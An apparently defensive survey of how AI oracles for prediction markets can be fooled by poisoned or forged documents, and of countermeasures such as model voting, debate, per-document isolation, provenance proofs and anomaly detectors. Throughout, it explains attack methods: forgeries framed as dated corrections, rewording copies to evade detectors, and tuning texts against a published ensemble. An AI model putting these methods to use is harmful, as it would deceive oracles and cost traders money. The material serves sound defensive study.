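The vote held up reasonably well against one forged document but poorly against two, even though most of the documents were still genuine. When every document was forged, the models almost always agreed on the attacker's answer. Agreement was nearly as high when there were no forgeries and almost every answer was right, so the figures don't support the researchers' claim that agreement is "anti-correlated" with correctness in general. Agreement seems to have measured how consistent the documents were with one another.

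A rough check of these figures suggests that the overlap Kota found in honest errors also occurs under poisoning. With three forged documents, the attacker won 60% of the questions. If the models had erred independently, each would have been fooled about 57% of the time, and they would have been unanimous on about a quarter of the questions. Their average agreement of 0.84 implies that they were unanimous on at least half. The errors probably overlap because some forgeries are more convincing than others to any reader.

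In a separate comparison, the search software chose the documents, and the attacker had planted five forgeries per question. A single unprotected model gave the attacker's answer 56% of the time, and the complete system with its three-model vote gave it 62% of the time. On a second collection of documents, the rates were 86% and 85%. Mohanty and colleagues blame the increase on an earlier step, which ranks documents by how far they agree with one another. Because the forgeries agreed, the system sometimes threw out the genuine document and voted on the rest. The researchers also saw cases in which Claude, the strongest of the three models, was right and the other two outvoted it.

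The experiment probably made the defence look better than it would in a real oracle. The ranking step gave the forged documents a lower score because the researchers had labelled their source as poisoned, which a real forger would not do. The models may also have learned where the Titanic sank from their training data, which would not include last night's news. On the other hand, the Llama model was very small by current standards, and a stronger third model might have helped.

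Even strong and varied models would have helped little where a contract depends on one database. All nine models that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested accepted the false record, so a vote among them would have returned the same false verdict.

### Attacks that carry over between models

Models differ in how easily the same material fools them. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 poisoning scenarios on five models, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 46.7% against GPT-5.3 to 93.3% against Llama 4. These are rough estimates, with 15 cases per model, but the gap is large. Chen and colleagues also found a large gap in their web-search tests.

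Such differences help an ensemble only if most of its members are resistant. If GPT-5.3 voted with two models as vulnerable as Llama 4, an attack would succeed 93% of the time even if the three erred independently, compared with 47% against GPT-5.3 alone.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured whether different models have different weak points, using prompt injections that divert an AI agent from its task as it browses a website. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, with a high of 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many injections that worked on weaker models failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 were therefore roughly a subset of those that worked on the weaker models.

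If that pattern held exactly, any text that fooled the middle of three models would also fool the weakest, and those two would outvote the strongest. The ensemble would therefore be exactly as resistant as its middle model. Voting would be reasonable for an operator who can't tell which model is strongest, but one who can would do better to use that model alone.

An attacker could therefore test texts on the strongest model in a published ensemble until one fools it. She then needs to fool only one of the other two models to win the vote. If the text has an 82.5% chance of fooling each of them, her chance of winning is at least 82.5%, and about 97% if the two err independently. She could also test texts only on the two weakest models and ignore the strongest. Or she could write a separate page for each model, since a packet of ten documents has room for several.

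An attacker may not need to know which models the operator uses. *Confundo* (2026) describes a method of generating poisoned documents that remain effective when the attacker knows neither the search software nor the model that will answer. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes training a language model to write prompt injections against one frontier model, then using it against others, including GPT-6-Luna. It reports strong results on models that the attacking model had not seen. In this case the attacking model's skill carries over, and it can write new text for each target. Replacing the ensemble's members shortly before settlement would work better against a text tuned to the old members than against an attacker who can generate new texts in minutes.

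The most discouraging figures come from open models. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested 11 models on 11 sets of questions and found that a single malicious document could make them answer "Yes" to whatever question they received, often with a success rate close to 100%. Larger models were no safer. The models the paper names, from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families, are all small or old, and hidden instructions hardly ever worked on the mostly newer models that Chen and colleagues tested. But a platform may prefer small open models because outsiders can rerun them to audit its answers, and if it used three of them, one document might control them all.

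Most of these experiments measured attacks on agents or on general question answering, so the transfer rates for false reports about events could be lower. But a plain false statement does not need to be tuned to a particular model. A forged press release that would convince a human editor has a fair chance of fooling any model that reads it.

### Letting the models argue

Some designers hope that models will correct each other if they can see each other's reasoning, but this lowered accuracy in Kota's second design. The three models answered separately, then each read the other two's anonymised answers and arguments and could revise its own. The majority vote that followed was 76.11% accurate, nearly seven points below the simple vote and five below the worst single model.

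The debate produced 81 fewer correct verdicts than the simple vote. Kota attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which one model's confident wrong answer leads others to abandon a right one. The thesis's counts don't support this as the main cause. Across the whole experiment, models revised 88 of 3,567 answers, changing 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. Even if every harmful revision had made a verdict wrong and no helpful one had corrected any, revisions could explain only 45 of the 81 lost verdicts.

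The models were already less accurate before they read each other's arguments. Subtracting the revisions from the final scores gives an opening-round accuracy of about 75% for OpenAI's model and 76% for the other two. The same models had scored 81% to 82% when working alone on the same questions.

The unanimous answers support the same conclusion. In the simple vote, the models were unanimous on 978 questions and right on 88.34% of them, which leaves 114 wrong verdicts. In the debate's opening round, they were unanimous on 1,002 and right on 80.24%, which leaves 198. The difference of 84 is slightly more than the total gap of 81 mistakes between the two designs. On the questions where the models disagreed, the simple vote made 89 mistakes and the debate made 86.

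Something else must have differed between the two runs. Kota writes that the opening round was identical to the independent vote, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The debate prompt contains an instruction to answer "based only on the evidence provided" and a claim that the evidence comes "from reputable sources". The instruction might make a model answer "No" more often when a packet lacks explicit confirmation, which was already a common mistake. This is a guess, and a difference in how the program formatted the evidence could also be responsible. The confusion over which OpenAI model took part can't explain the gap, because DeepSeek and Llama also did worse.

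Kota's experiment shows that debate rarely changed anything, at least when the instructions told models to keep their answers unless they found a specific error. It doesn't establish that debate harms an oracle. A fair comparison would feed the same opening answers into both designs. The phrase about reputable sources would be a poor choice for any oracle that might face an attacker, since it would describe forged evidence as reputable too.

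Other evidence also shows that debate can lead models into mistakes. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate sometimes lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, and that models often abandoned correct answers to agree with their peers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models working on logic problems ended with the right answer over 97% of the time when they began in a correct majority. They did so less often when they faced a wrong majority, and the size of the drop depended on the model. If a forged article has already fooled two of the three models, the third would face a wrong majority.

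An attacker might also control one of the debaters, for instance in a network where independent operators each run a model. *MADBench* (2026) tested groups of five in which the attacker controlled three and had them all give the same wrong answer. The attack succeeded 28.3% of the time. Three colluders would have won every plain majority vote, so the benchmark presumably combined the answers in some other way. At most 3.26% of the honest models that began with the right answer gave it up. The researchers caution that the attackers' arguments were fairly simple and that better ones, with supporting evidence, might be more effective.

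For an oracle run by one operator, the more likely problem is a benign model that has been given false information. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three models in a group, then compared debate with a simple majority vote among the same number of misinformed models. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge. With one misinformed model, debate was never significantly better than voting. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed model sometimes changed the answers of the other two, which would have outvoted it in a simple vote.

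With two or three misinformed members, debate usually did better than voting, by up to 24 points. With a shared packet, all three members have read the false passage, so debate might be more useful to an oracle under attack than Kota's results suggest. But groups in which every member had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single model that had not. Debate's advantage also depended on the model, and Llama-3.3 did worse in debate than in a vote on the common-sense questions. Becker and colleagues used three copies of the same model in each group and selected passages that reliably misled models, so the figures may not apply to a group of different models facing an average forger.

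They also tried adding a sentence that warned the models the extra information might be unreliable. When all three models had read the false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of debates that ended in a vote by up to 18 points. When the passage was true, it lowered accuracy little or not at all. They separately tried adding another model that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. This never raised accuracy, perhaps because the debaters had already settled on their answers.

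## Separate sources and proof of origin

Models that vote or debate do badly when they have all read the same false passage. An oracle's designer can vary the evidence instead of the models. Chaos Labs, a company that builds oracles for blockchain applications, has tried both approaches. Its *Edge AI Alpha Release* describes a council that handles each question using models from providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its earlier oracle, for a market on the 2024 American presidential election, relied on news organisations named in advance.

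Separate sources bear more directly on poisoning because they change the attacker's task. If every model reads the same packet, an attacker who gets a forged page into it reaches a fourth model with no extra work. To corrupt a fourth newspaper that does its own reporting, she has to deceive, bribe or hack another newsroom. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that three AI agents that share a collection of documents or an upstream tool may supply much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.

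### How far one source can move a verdict

*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, limits what an attacker gains from one source. It concerns contracts whose value follows a model's running estimate of an event's probability, but the same arithmetic applies to a final verdict.

Suppose source j, read alone, implies a probability pⱼ that the event happened, and the oracle gives it weight wⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The oracle's estimate is

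P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

If an attacker changes source i, only the term wᵢpᵢ changes. Since pᵢ can move by at most 1, P can move by at most wᵢ. With n equally weighted sources, one corrupted source moves the estimate by at most 1/n.

Suppose a minister has resigned, ten equally weighted news sites each imply a probability of 0.9, and the oracle returns Yes if the average is above 0.5. An attacker who makes one site imply 0 lowers the average to 0.81. Corrupting four sites lowers it to 0.54 and corrupting five lowers it to 0.45, so she needs five to change the answer. If each site had implied only 0.6, she would need two. Under the hackathon prototype's 80% rule, corrupting two of the sites at 0.9 would trigger refunds, because the average would fall to 0.72.

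The limit holds for a system that actually takes an average. A model that reads ten articles together may give one of them far more than a tenth of the weight, as GPT-5 seems to have done with the single false article in *Synthetic Web*. The proposal treats the average as a simplification, roughly equivalent to running the model on each source separately and combining the results.

A second theorem in the proposal covers a model that updates its estimate using all the evidence. If there are enough sources, and they are independent of one another given the truth, an attacker can expect to shift the estimate only slightly. But the proof assumes that she can't see the other evidence when she writes hers. This assumption fits news poorly, because a forger can read other reports before writing an article that explains them away.

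### One report on six sites

Both results also assume that the sources are independent. Suppose the attacker plants one false denial of the resignation, and six of the ten sites copy it. The other four each still imply 0.9, so the average falls to 0.36 and the oracle returns No. The attacker needed to corrupt only one report instead of five sites. The limit still holds if the oracle applies it to each report's origin, since the copied denial has a weight of 0.6, but the packet shows ten different addresses.

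Copying on this scale is normal in journalism. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matches. Some 835 groups of near-copies spanned six or more outlets. In a labelled sample of 150 pairs, 52 pairs consisted of articles based on the same news agency story, and 40 consisted of articles from newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by text such as login pages.

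The researchers then tested whether models count copies as confirmation. They showed four models false claims about invented people, in reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
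| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The two smaller models accepted far more lies when three outlets carried the same text, although the second and third copies added no information. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a lie from a single report, so the copies made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept significantly more lies with three identical copies than with one, but it accepted every lie when the three reports were worded differently. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also reports that most models partly discount exact repetition. A forger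 would therefore do better to reword the report for each site, which a language model can do in seconds.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently followed the note about a single source. With the note, it called most claims false, treating true and false ones much the same. When it could answer Unsure, it did so every time, which is the sensible response. An oracle that allows only Yes or No could wrongly answer No when a correct story comes from only one news agency.

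A designer can instead remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the models one report from each group of copies. With the copies removed, phi4 accepted 9% of the false claims, down from 57–67%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

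Finding the copies is the hard part. A program that compared overlapping five-word sequences caught 92% of reprints with ordinary newspaper edits, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. A second test checks how many of the people, places and organisations in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one, because independent reporters usually mention some new names. With both tests, phi4 accepted 14% of lies that a model had reworded, and 34% when the model had also added invented details. The second test detected only 17% of the reports that human journalists had derived from a shared source.

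Neither test helps against a forger who writes several separate stories supporting the same lie, and the researchers leave this problem open. Chen and colleagues' seemingly independent fake pages would be hard to catch for the same reason.

### Judging each document alone

Limiting a single source's influence requires keeping the sources apart. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this, called RobustRAG. It retrieves ten passages and calls the model ten times, each time with the question and one passage, so a hidden instruction in one passage can't affect how the model reads the other nine. The model must reply "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant. A program then combines the replies.

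For multiple-choice questions, the program counts votes, which is all a Yes-or-No contract needs. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each reply, keeps those that appear in enough replies, and has the model answer from the keywords alone. Another version combines the model's predictions for each successive word.

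Suppose an attacker plants one of the ten passages, pushing out the lowest-ranked genuine one. Of the nine genuine passages left, six lead the model to Yes, two to No and one to "I don't know". Whatever its wording, the planted passage can add only one vote for No, making it six to three. In general, the verdict is safe if the genuine passages' lead is larger than the number of planted ones. If all the genuine passages agree, the system can tolerate four planted passages out of ten but not five.

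The guarantee holds whatever the planted text says and wherever it appears, even if the attacker knows the whole system. With one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about news, depending on the model, and to 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Attacks on the remaining questions can still fail. When the researchers attacked the short-answer questions, the system gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, compared with as much as 97% without the defence.

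The certificate is a way of grading a system on past questions, since computing it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine, and a live oracle has neither. Its operator can still infer something from the votes. If at most one passage is planted and Yes leads by at least two votes, the genuine passages alone also favour Yes. But the operator has to assume that at most one passage is planted, and copying can undermine that assumption, because six honest newspapers that repeat a forged agency story do as much damage as six planted passages.

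Reading passages separately also reduces accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy on questions fell by at most seven percentage points, usually much less, and that the system took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to run. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) later measured larger losses in *RAGSentinel*, of 16 to 21 points, on questions that require facts from more than one document. When one document in ten was poisoned, the system still gave the attacker's answer for 19% to 40% of those questions.

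Some contracts have the same structure. A model may need a date from each of two articles to decide whether an interest-rate rise came before or after a GDP report. In Kota's Medicaid example, one article might give the size of the cuts and another might report that the bill had become law. A reader who sees only one article would have to say "I don't know".

### Newer filters and an attack on them

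*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RobustRAG, is designed to recover this lost information. It also gets a separate answer from each document. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents together, so it can combine facts again.

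When answering news questions with GPT-4o-mini, this system was 76% accurate without an attack, compared with 77% for an undefended system and 71% for RobustRAG. When the researchers put a malicious instruction in the top-ranked document, its accuracy fell to 70%, while the undefended system's fell to 49%. Its mathematical guarantee is narrower than RobustRAG's and holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the smaller model rarely misjudges a contradiction.

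Xiang and colleagues ignore search rankings because attackers can manipulate them, while Shen and colleagues use them because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Rankings probably help with a contract on a Fed decision. They should help less with an obscure event that happened an hour ago, when few established pages compete for the top place.

RAGSentinel uses a separate model to convert the question into a vector, once alone and once with each document, and measures how far each document shifts it. It then subtracts the average shift, finds a central point among the remaining differences, discards the outliers and passes on at most half the documents. With one poisoned document in ten, the attacker's answer won at most 11% of the time. With two, it won less than 14% of the time, but with about four or more, it won more often than the right answer. RAGSentinel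 provably removes all the poisoned documents if they are in the minority and the separate model places them far enough from the genuine ones. The second condition depends on how that model represents text, so an operator can't guarantee that it will hold for future news.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the combined meaning of the evidence. This is less useful to an oracle than a margin of votes, because even a small shift in meaning may change the answer from Yes to No. Other defences, such as those in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), act earlier, while the search software is choosing documents. They have difficulty with forgeries such as a fake report of a minister's resignation, because it closely matches a question about whether the minister has resigned.

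Every method that follows the majority can fail on breaking news. If the minister resigns at 11 p.m., the packet may contain one true report and nine older articles in which he promises to stay. The true report is then the outlier, and a filter could discard it. Restricting the search to the last hour would remove the older articles, but it might leave only one document and nothing to check it against.

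Attackers can also present a false answer as a correction. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, first asked the target system six questions to learn which records and institutions it relies on. They then planted one document that gave the true answer as the earlier record and reported a dated correction. In one example, the document gave 23 as the earlier episode count for a television season, then cited a production record that changed it to 24. Against a defence of the RobustRAG type, the single document still led the system to the false answer for 43%, 39% and 20% of the questions in three test sets. One vote should lose to several for the right answer, so many of the genuine passages probably didn't contain that answer.

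This style of forgery suits prediction markets, where much of the evidence consists of updates. A false article could quote the minister's promise to stay, link to genuine reports of it, and add that he changed his mind at midnight, without contradicting any of those reports. An AI oracle that answers questions from the public would also let an attacker do the preliminary questioning for free.

### What a proof of origin establishes

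An oracle can check where a document came from instead of judging its content. A provenance proof is cryptographic evidence that a document came unaltered from a particular site. Chaos Labs' *Chaos Proofs Oracles* describes a system that uses these proofs for OutcomeMarket, the trading firm Wintermute's market on the 2024 election. The designers first declared their sources, such as the Associated Press, CNN or Fox. The oracle then proved that an article came from one of them, a language model extracted the winner's name, and several nodes had to agree on the result.

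An ordinary secure web connection doesn't produce this kind of proof. When a browser opens AP's site, the server presents a certificate showing that it controls the site's name, and the two agree on secret keys that protect what they exchange. The server doesn't sign the article. Since the browser has the same keys as the server, the user could invent an article and a matching record of the session, and an outsider couldn't tell that they were fake.

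Tools such as TLSNotary solve this by having a third party hold part of the keys during the session, so the browser's owner cannot forge the record alone. The third party then signs a statement about the record. According to a description of a similar system that the crypto exchange MEXC republished, the proof shows that a node connected to a server with a valid certificate for a named site, and shows what the node sent and received. Chaos Labs uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a node prove such facts without revealing private details.

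The proof still depends on a trusted third party, as a contributor to *zkTLS*, a thread on a developers' forum, points out. If the node and the third party collude, they can forge a session. Requiring several nodes to agree helps only if different people run the nodes and their third parties.

A provenance proof would stop a node operator from inventing an AP story. It would also expose a lookalike site, because the name on the certificate wouldn't match the declared source. But ISW's altered map, the Paris temperature readings and a threatened reporter's rewritten article would have passed, because each would have come from the genuine source. The proof also authenticates whatever else the server sends, including a reader's comment with a hidden instruction.

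Chaos Labs acknowledges this by saying that its oracles do not act as arbiters of truth. The model only has to find a publisher's explicit statement of who won. This leaves less room for misreading, but if a declared source explicitly names the wrong winner, that statement determines the result.

The technique can also show when a page changed, a use the launch post only hints at. Chaos Labs complains that publishers can change pages silently and that web archives miss many of the changes. An oracle that stored a proof of ISW's map every hour would have had a reliable record of when the false advance appeared, which ISW and 404 Media disagree about.

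### Approved publishers or open search

A proof of origin needs a list of acceptable origins, and the Ethereum proposal likewise recommends restricting the model to approved sources. Such a list blocks most of the attacks in the web-search experiments. Someone who registers three new websites and fills them with forged reports cannot get those reports into the packet, however convincing they are.

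One commenter on the proposal objected that an oracle with a list of trusted sources could read them directly, without a language model. That is true when a publisher offers a feed of election results or football scores, but a model is still useful when the answer is in prose and someone has to compare it with a contract's wording. Even then, as the objection implies, the protection comes mostly from the list, and a better model can't make up for a bad list.

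However, a short list makes each publisher on it a more valuable target. With three equally weighted publishers, each contributes a third of the average, and two can decide a majority vote. One false report decides the vote if the other two publishers reprint it. An attacker can also use a public list to choose whose passwords to steal.

An attacker can also reuse a corrupted publisher. Suppose it costs $400,000 to corrupt two of the three. For an attacker with a million shares bought at 5 cents each, that adds 40 cents per share, so she needs a 45% chance of being paid to break even. If the same two publishers settle ten contracts of that size, the added cost falls to 4 cents per share and she needs only a 9% chance. The publishers may not have to lie ten times, because several platforms may offer contracts on the same event and approve the same publishers.

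Shen and colleagues measured a similar effect when they gave higher-ranked documents more weight. In one version of their system, the top document out of 50 had about 10% of the weight and the bottom one less than 0.1%. With the small model Mistral-7B, accuracy on news questions was 72% after an attack on the bottom document and 54% after an attack on the top one. The weighting protects well against the most likely attacker, but it allows more damage from one who reaches the most trusted source.

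A list of approved publishers works well for events that several large newsrooms cover independently, such as a national election, because an attacker would need to corrupt a major outlet, and its rivals would soon contradict it. The list works badly for events such as a minister's resignation in a small country, which the local press may report hours before any approved publisher does. For these events, an oracle could search beyond the list and count only one report per owner or original story. That would restore some protection, but current methods are poor at detecting copies that a forger has carefully reworded.

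### Events with one source

When an event has only a single source, there is nothing to diversify. In that case n is 1 and the limit on the source's influence is 1, so whoever controls it controls the verdict. Xiang and colleagues state the general condition that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a human reader couldn't find the answer from the passages alone. If an event has only one witness, a single forgery breaks this condition by producing a tie. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which studies a different defence, similarly assumes an honest majority whose members repeat the same information. Mohanty and colleagues note that every such rule for combining evidence gets worse once most of the inputs are corrupted.

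Some events by nature have only one source. If a company's founder says in a private meeting that she will step down, everything published about it may come from one participant. Ten articles would then give a false impression of safety. Removing the copies would at least reveal that the oracle had a single source, but not whether that source was telling the truth.

In other cases, the contract's wording prevents an oracle from using a second source. In the Paris case, an oracle that consulted neighbouring weather stations would have had good reason to suspect the airport's instrument, but the rules would not have let it use the other stations' figures. In the *Oracle Poisoning* study, a second source made the models much less likely to accept false records, but an oracle gets that benefit only if its rules let it base its answer on the second source.

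A contract could instead settle on the middle value from three stations. Suppose the airport's true high for the day was 18.8°C and two other stations recorded 18.4°C and 18.6°C. The middle value is 18.6°C, and it stays there if somebody heats the airport's sensor to 22°C. One heated sensor could still change the outcome if the other two readings fell on either side of a whole degree, but it could no longer move the result from 18 to 22 degrees. The same rule would help with the front line at Myrnohrad only if other organisations drew their own maps from their own evidence. Traders would also have to agree on how to combine the maps before they bet.

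## Detecting anomalies and declining to answer

Anomaly detection means looking for anything unusual in the evidence, the verdict or the trading. The Paris contract tied its verdict to one thermometer, but an oracle could still have compared that thermometer with others nearby before paying. If the readings didn't match, it could have held the money and sent the question to human or token-holder review, which is called escalation.

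An anomaly is not proof of an attack. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) discusses price feeds that smooth away abnormal values, and points out that outliers are not necessarily wrong. For example, an accurate report of a minister's sudden resignation would be an outlier. An attacker who knows what a detector looks for can also try to make their evidence look normal.

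### Disagreement and low confidence

To test whether an oracle can detect which of its own verdicts are likely to be wrong, Kota grouped the three models' independent answers to the 1,189 Kalshi questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above or below the median of 0.91. The last column is calculated from the thesis's percentages.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct | Wrong verdicts |
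|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split, higher confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

Split votes were right only 57.82% of the time overall, so disagreement is a good reason to hold a payout. But 114 of the 203 wrong verdicts were unanimous, and an oracle that escalated only split votes would have paid out on all of them. Confidence helped identify these unanimous errors, 102 of which were in the lower half by confidence, but it made almost no difference when the models disagreed.

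Kota therefore suggests paying automatically only when the models are unanimous and confident. That rule would have settled 47% of the questions at 97.87% accuracy and sent the other 626 to review. The reviewers would have received 191 of the 203 wrong verdicts, mixed in with 435 correct ones.

A platform that finds this too much work can choose a looser rule. Kota scores each question by the models' average confidence, plus 1 if they were unanimous, and ranks the questions by score. Paying automatically on the top half of the ranking gives 97.47% accuracy, and paying on the top three-quarters gives 90.12%.

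These figures depend on the mix of questions. Disagreement was a weaker sign of error on questions about companies and cryptocurrency, where the verdicts were least reliable. On the 50 questions about companies, the majority was wrong 21 times but the models disagreed only ten times, so at least 11 of the mistakes were unanimous. The same calculation gives at least 11 unanimous mistakes among the 59 questions on cryptocurrency.

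Some of the unanimous mistakes happened because the models had to answer Yes or No. One contract asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but all ten documents in the packet were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No, reasoning that a forecast doesn't show that something happened. Kota proposes letting them abstain, much as UMA's truth bot can answer Too Early. If two models abstained and one voted Yes, the question would go to review.

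### Forgeries that look like easy questions

The 97.87% figure applies to packets that nobody had tampered with. A careful forger would write a report that states the outcome outright, gives an acceptable date and uses the contract's own terms, all of which make it easier for three models to agree with high confidence. In the trivia experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, the models almost always agreed when every document was forged, and the models that Shah and Ozgur misled also stayed highly confident. A well-made forgery would therefore tend to produce the unanimous, confident verdict that leads to payment without review under Kota's rule.

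A forged announcement might keep a question from being flagged for review. An honest evidence packet about an obscure event is often thin, which tends to leave models divided or unsure, and that can trigger a review. The forgery can prevent this by supplying the missing confirmation.

Requiring unanimity still makes a mediocre forgery much less likely to succeed. A text that fools each of three models 30% of the time, independently, wins a majority vote 22% of the time but fools all three only 3% of the time. A text that fools each model half the time fools all three 13% of the time, and one that fools each 90% of the time fools all three 73% of the time. The true benefit is probably smaller, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kota suggests that disagreement could signal an attack, since a source that fooled only two models would produce a split vote, but did not test this. An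 attacker who can test a forgery against the published models would keep rewriting it until it fooled all three.

### Odd text

Instead of judging the verdict, a detector can examine the documents. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes one that gives each document a probability of being poisoned, based on five signals:

- wording typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions
- strange formatting, such as long stretches of capitals or repetition
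- contradictions between the first and second halves of the document
- contradictions with other documents
- a meaning far from the average of the batch

It then averages the documents' probabilities, giving more weight to documents that match the question closely. The weighting stops an odd but irrelevant page from triggering an alert, but averaging can also dilute a strong warning. If one of ten equally relevant documents scores 0.9 and the others score 0.05, the average is only 0.135.

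The paper acknowledges that the five signals do not cover a changed value in otherwise normal text. This gap is serious for an oracle because a contract often depends on a single date or number. An attacker who changed 18.8°C to 22°C on a genuine weather page would leave the wording and layout unchanged. The signal for contradictions between documents could catch the change only if another document contained the true figure.

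Mohanty and colleagues showed how fragile such a filter can be. Their full system, which included a filter that screened documents as they entered the collection, cut the success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* attack from 79% to 1%. They then reformatted the forged documents, removing the copy of the question at the start and adding a plausible title, but left the false claim unchanged. The filter's suspicion score fell from 0.5 to zero and all 500 documents got through, so the earlier 1% reflected how well the filter recognised one attacker's template.

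Filters that look for clumsy writing can do worse than guessing. They measure perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. Mohanty and colleagues cite results from the original attack paper in which this measure scored 0.25 on one collection and 0.12 on another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Scores this low mean the forgeries usually had lower perplexity than the genuine text. A designer could reverse the filter to flag text with unusually low perplexity, but it would presumably also flag honest articles that reporters wrote with a language model's help.

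People also have trouble spotting fluent forgeries. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with a background in language research judged 600 documents. They flagged 83.3% of the forgeries from an early attack that produced garbled text, 56.7% of those from *PoisonedRAG*, and 14.7% of those from the paper's own attack, which keeps the writing natural. The researchers caution that this does not prove their forgeries are indistinguishable from genuine text.

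### Clusters of similar documents

An attacker who plants several texts to support one lie tends to make them alike. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to clean a collection of documents before anyone queries it. It turns every document into a vector and links it to the ten most similar documents. It keeps only links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, then flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

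Across six collections, this detector flagged 1.9% of genuine documents and missed 5.7% of the forgeries from the basic *PoisonedRAG* attack. Two older detectors, which read each document alone, did much worse. PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of genuine documents, while DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of genuine documents but missed 98.4% of the forgeries.

Jin and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. When an attacker knew the method but not its settings, and used a language model to reword the forgeries so they were less alike, the share that *CleanBase* missed rose to 20%. When the attacker also knew the settings and the search software, and could optimise the forgeries against both, *CleanBase* missed 96%. An attacker who plants only two documents per question escapes detection, because *CleanBase* only detects groups of three or more.

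Evading detection makes the attack less effective. On a collection of financial questions, cutting the number of forgeries from five to two lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 29% even without a defence. The fully informed attack succeeded 39% of the time on average without *CleanBase*, compared with 49% for the version that made no attempt to hide. Jin and colleagues count this trade-off as evidence of robustness. But turning *CleanBase* on lowered the success rate only from 39% to 37%, so its main benefit was forcing the attacker to weaken her own attack.

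This method would be difficult to apply to news. When dozens of newspapers print the same agency story, their articles form the kind of tight cluster that *CleanBase* treats as malicious. Jin and colleagues found that losing genuine documents did little harm in their collections, because other documents contained the same information. With an agency story, those other documents would be copies of it, which *CleanBase* could also delete. Keeping one document from each cluster would work better for an oracle, but one forged document would then survive from each malicious cluster.

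### Search scores and decisive documents

A forgery written to match the question may match it better than any genuine document does. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that use the search software's scores to look for this. One measured the gap between scores, and another measured their spread. The researchers set both to give false alarms on about 1% of clean five-document packets.

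On one set of questions, each detector caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted document, but none of the 96 that used five. On a second set, the score-gap detector caught 32 of the 64 successful attacks with one planted document and the other detector caught 36, but each caught only 1 of 92 with five. This is probably because five forgeries can fill the whole packet and all score about equally well, leaving no gap to detect. A repeat of the test with another company's model showed the same pattern.

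Score detectors therefore work best against a lone forgery and *CleanBase* against a group. If an operator used both, an attacker would have to try a number of forgeries in between. Two would escape *CleanBase*, and Dahal and Xiong tested the score detectors only with one and five. Even a lone forgery escaped the score detectors about half the time on their second set of questions.

A different approach is to examine which evidence produced the answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) measures how much individual words in the documents influence the model. In one configuration, the method detected over 90% of attacks on nearly every model tested. In a more balanced configuration, it detected over 80%, and its best result was over 90% with a false alarm rate slightly above 10%.

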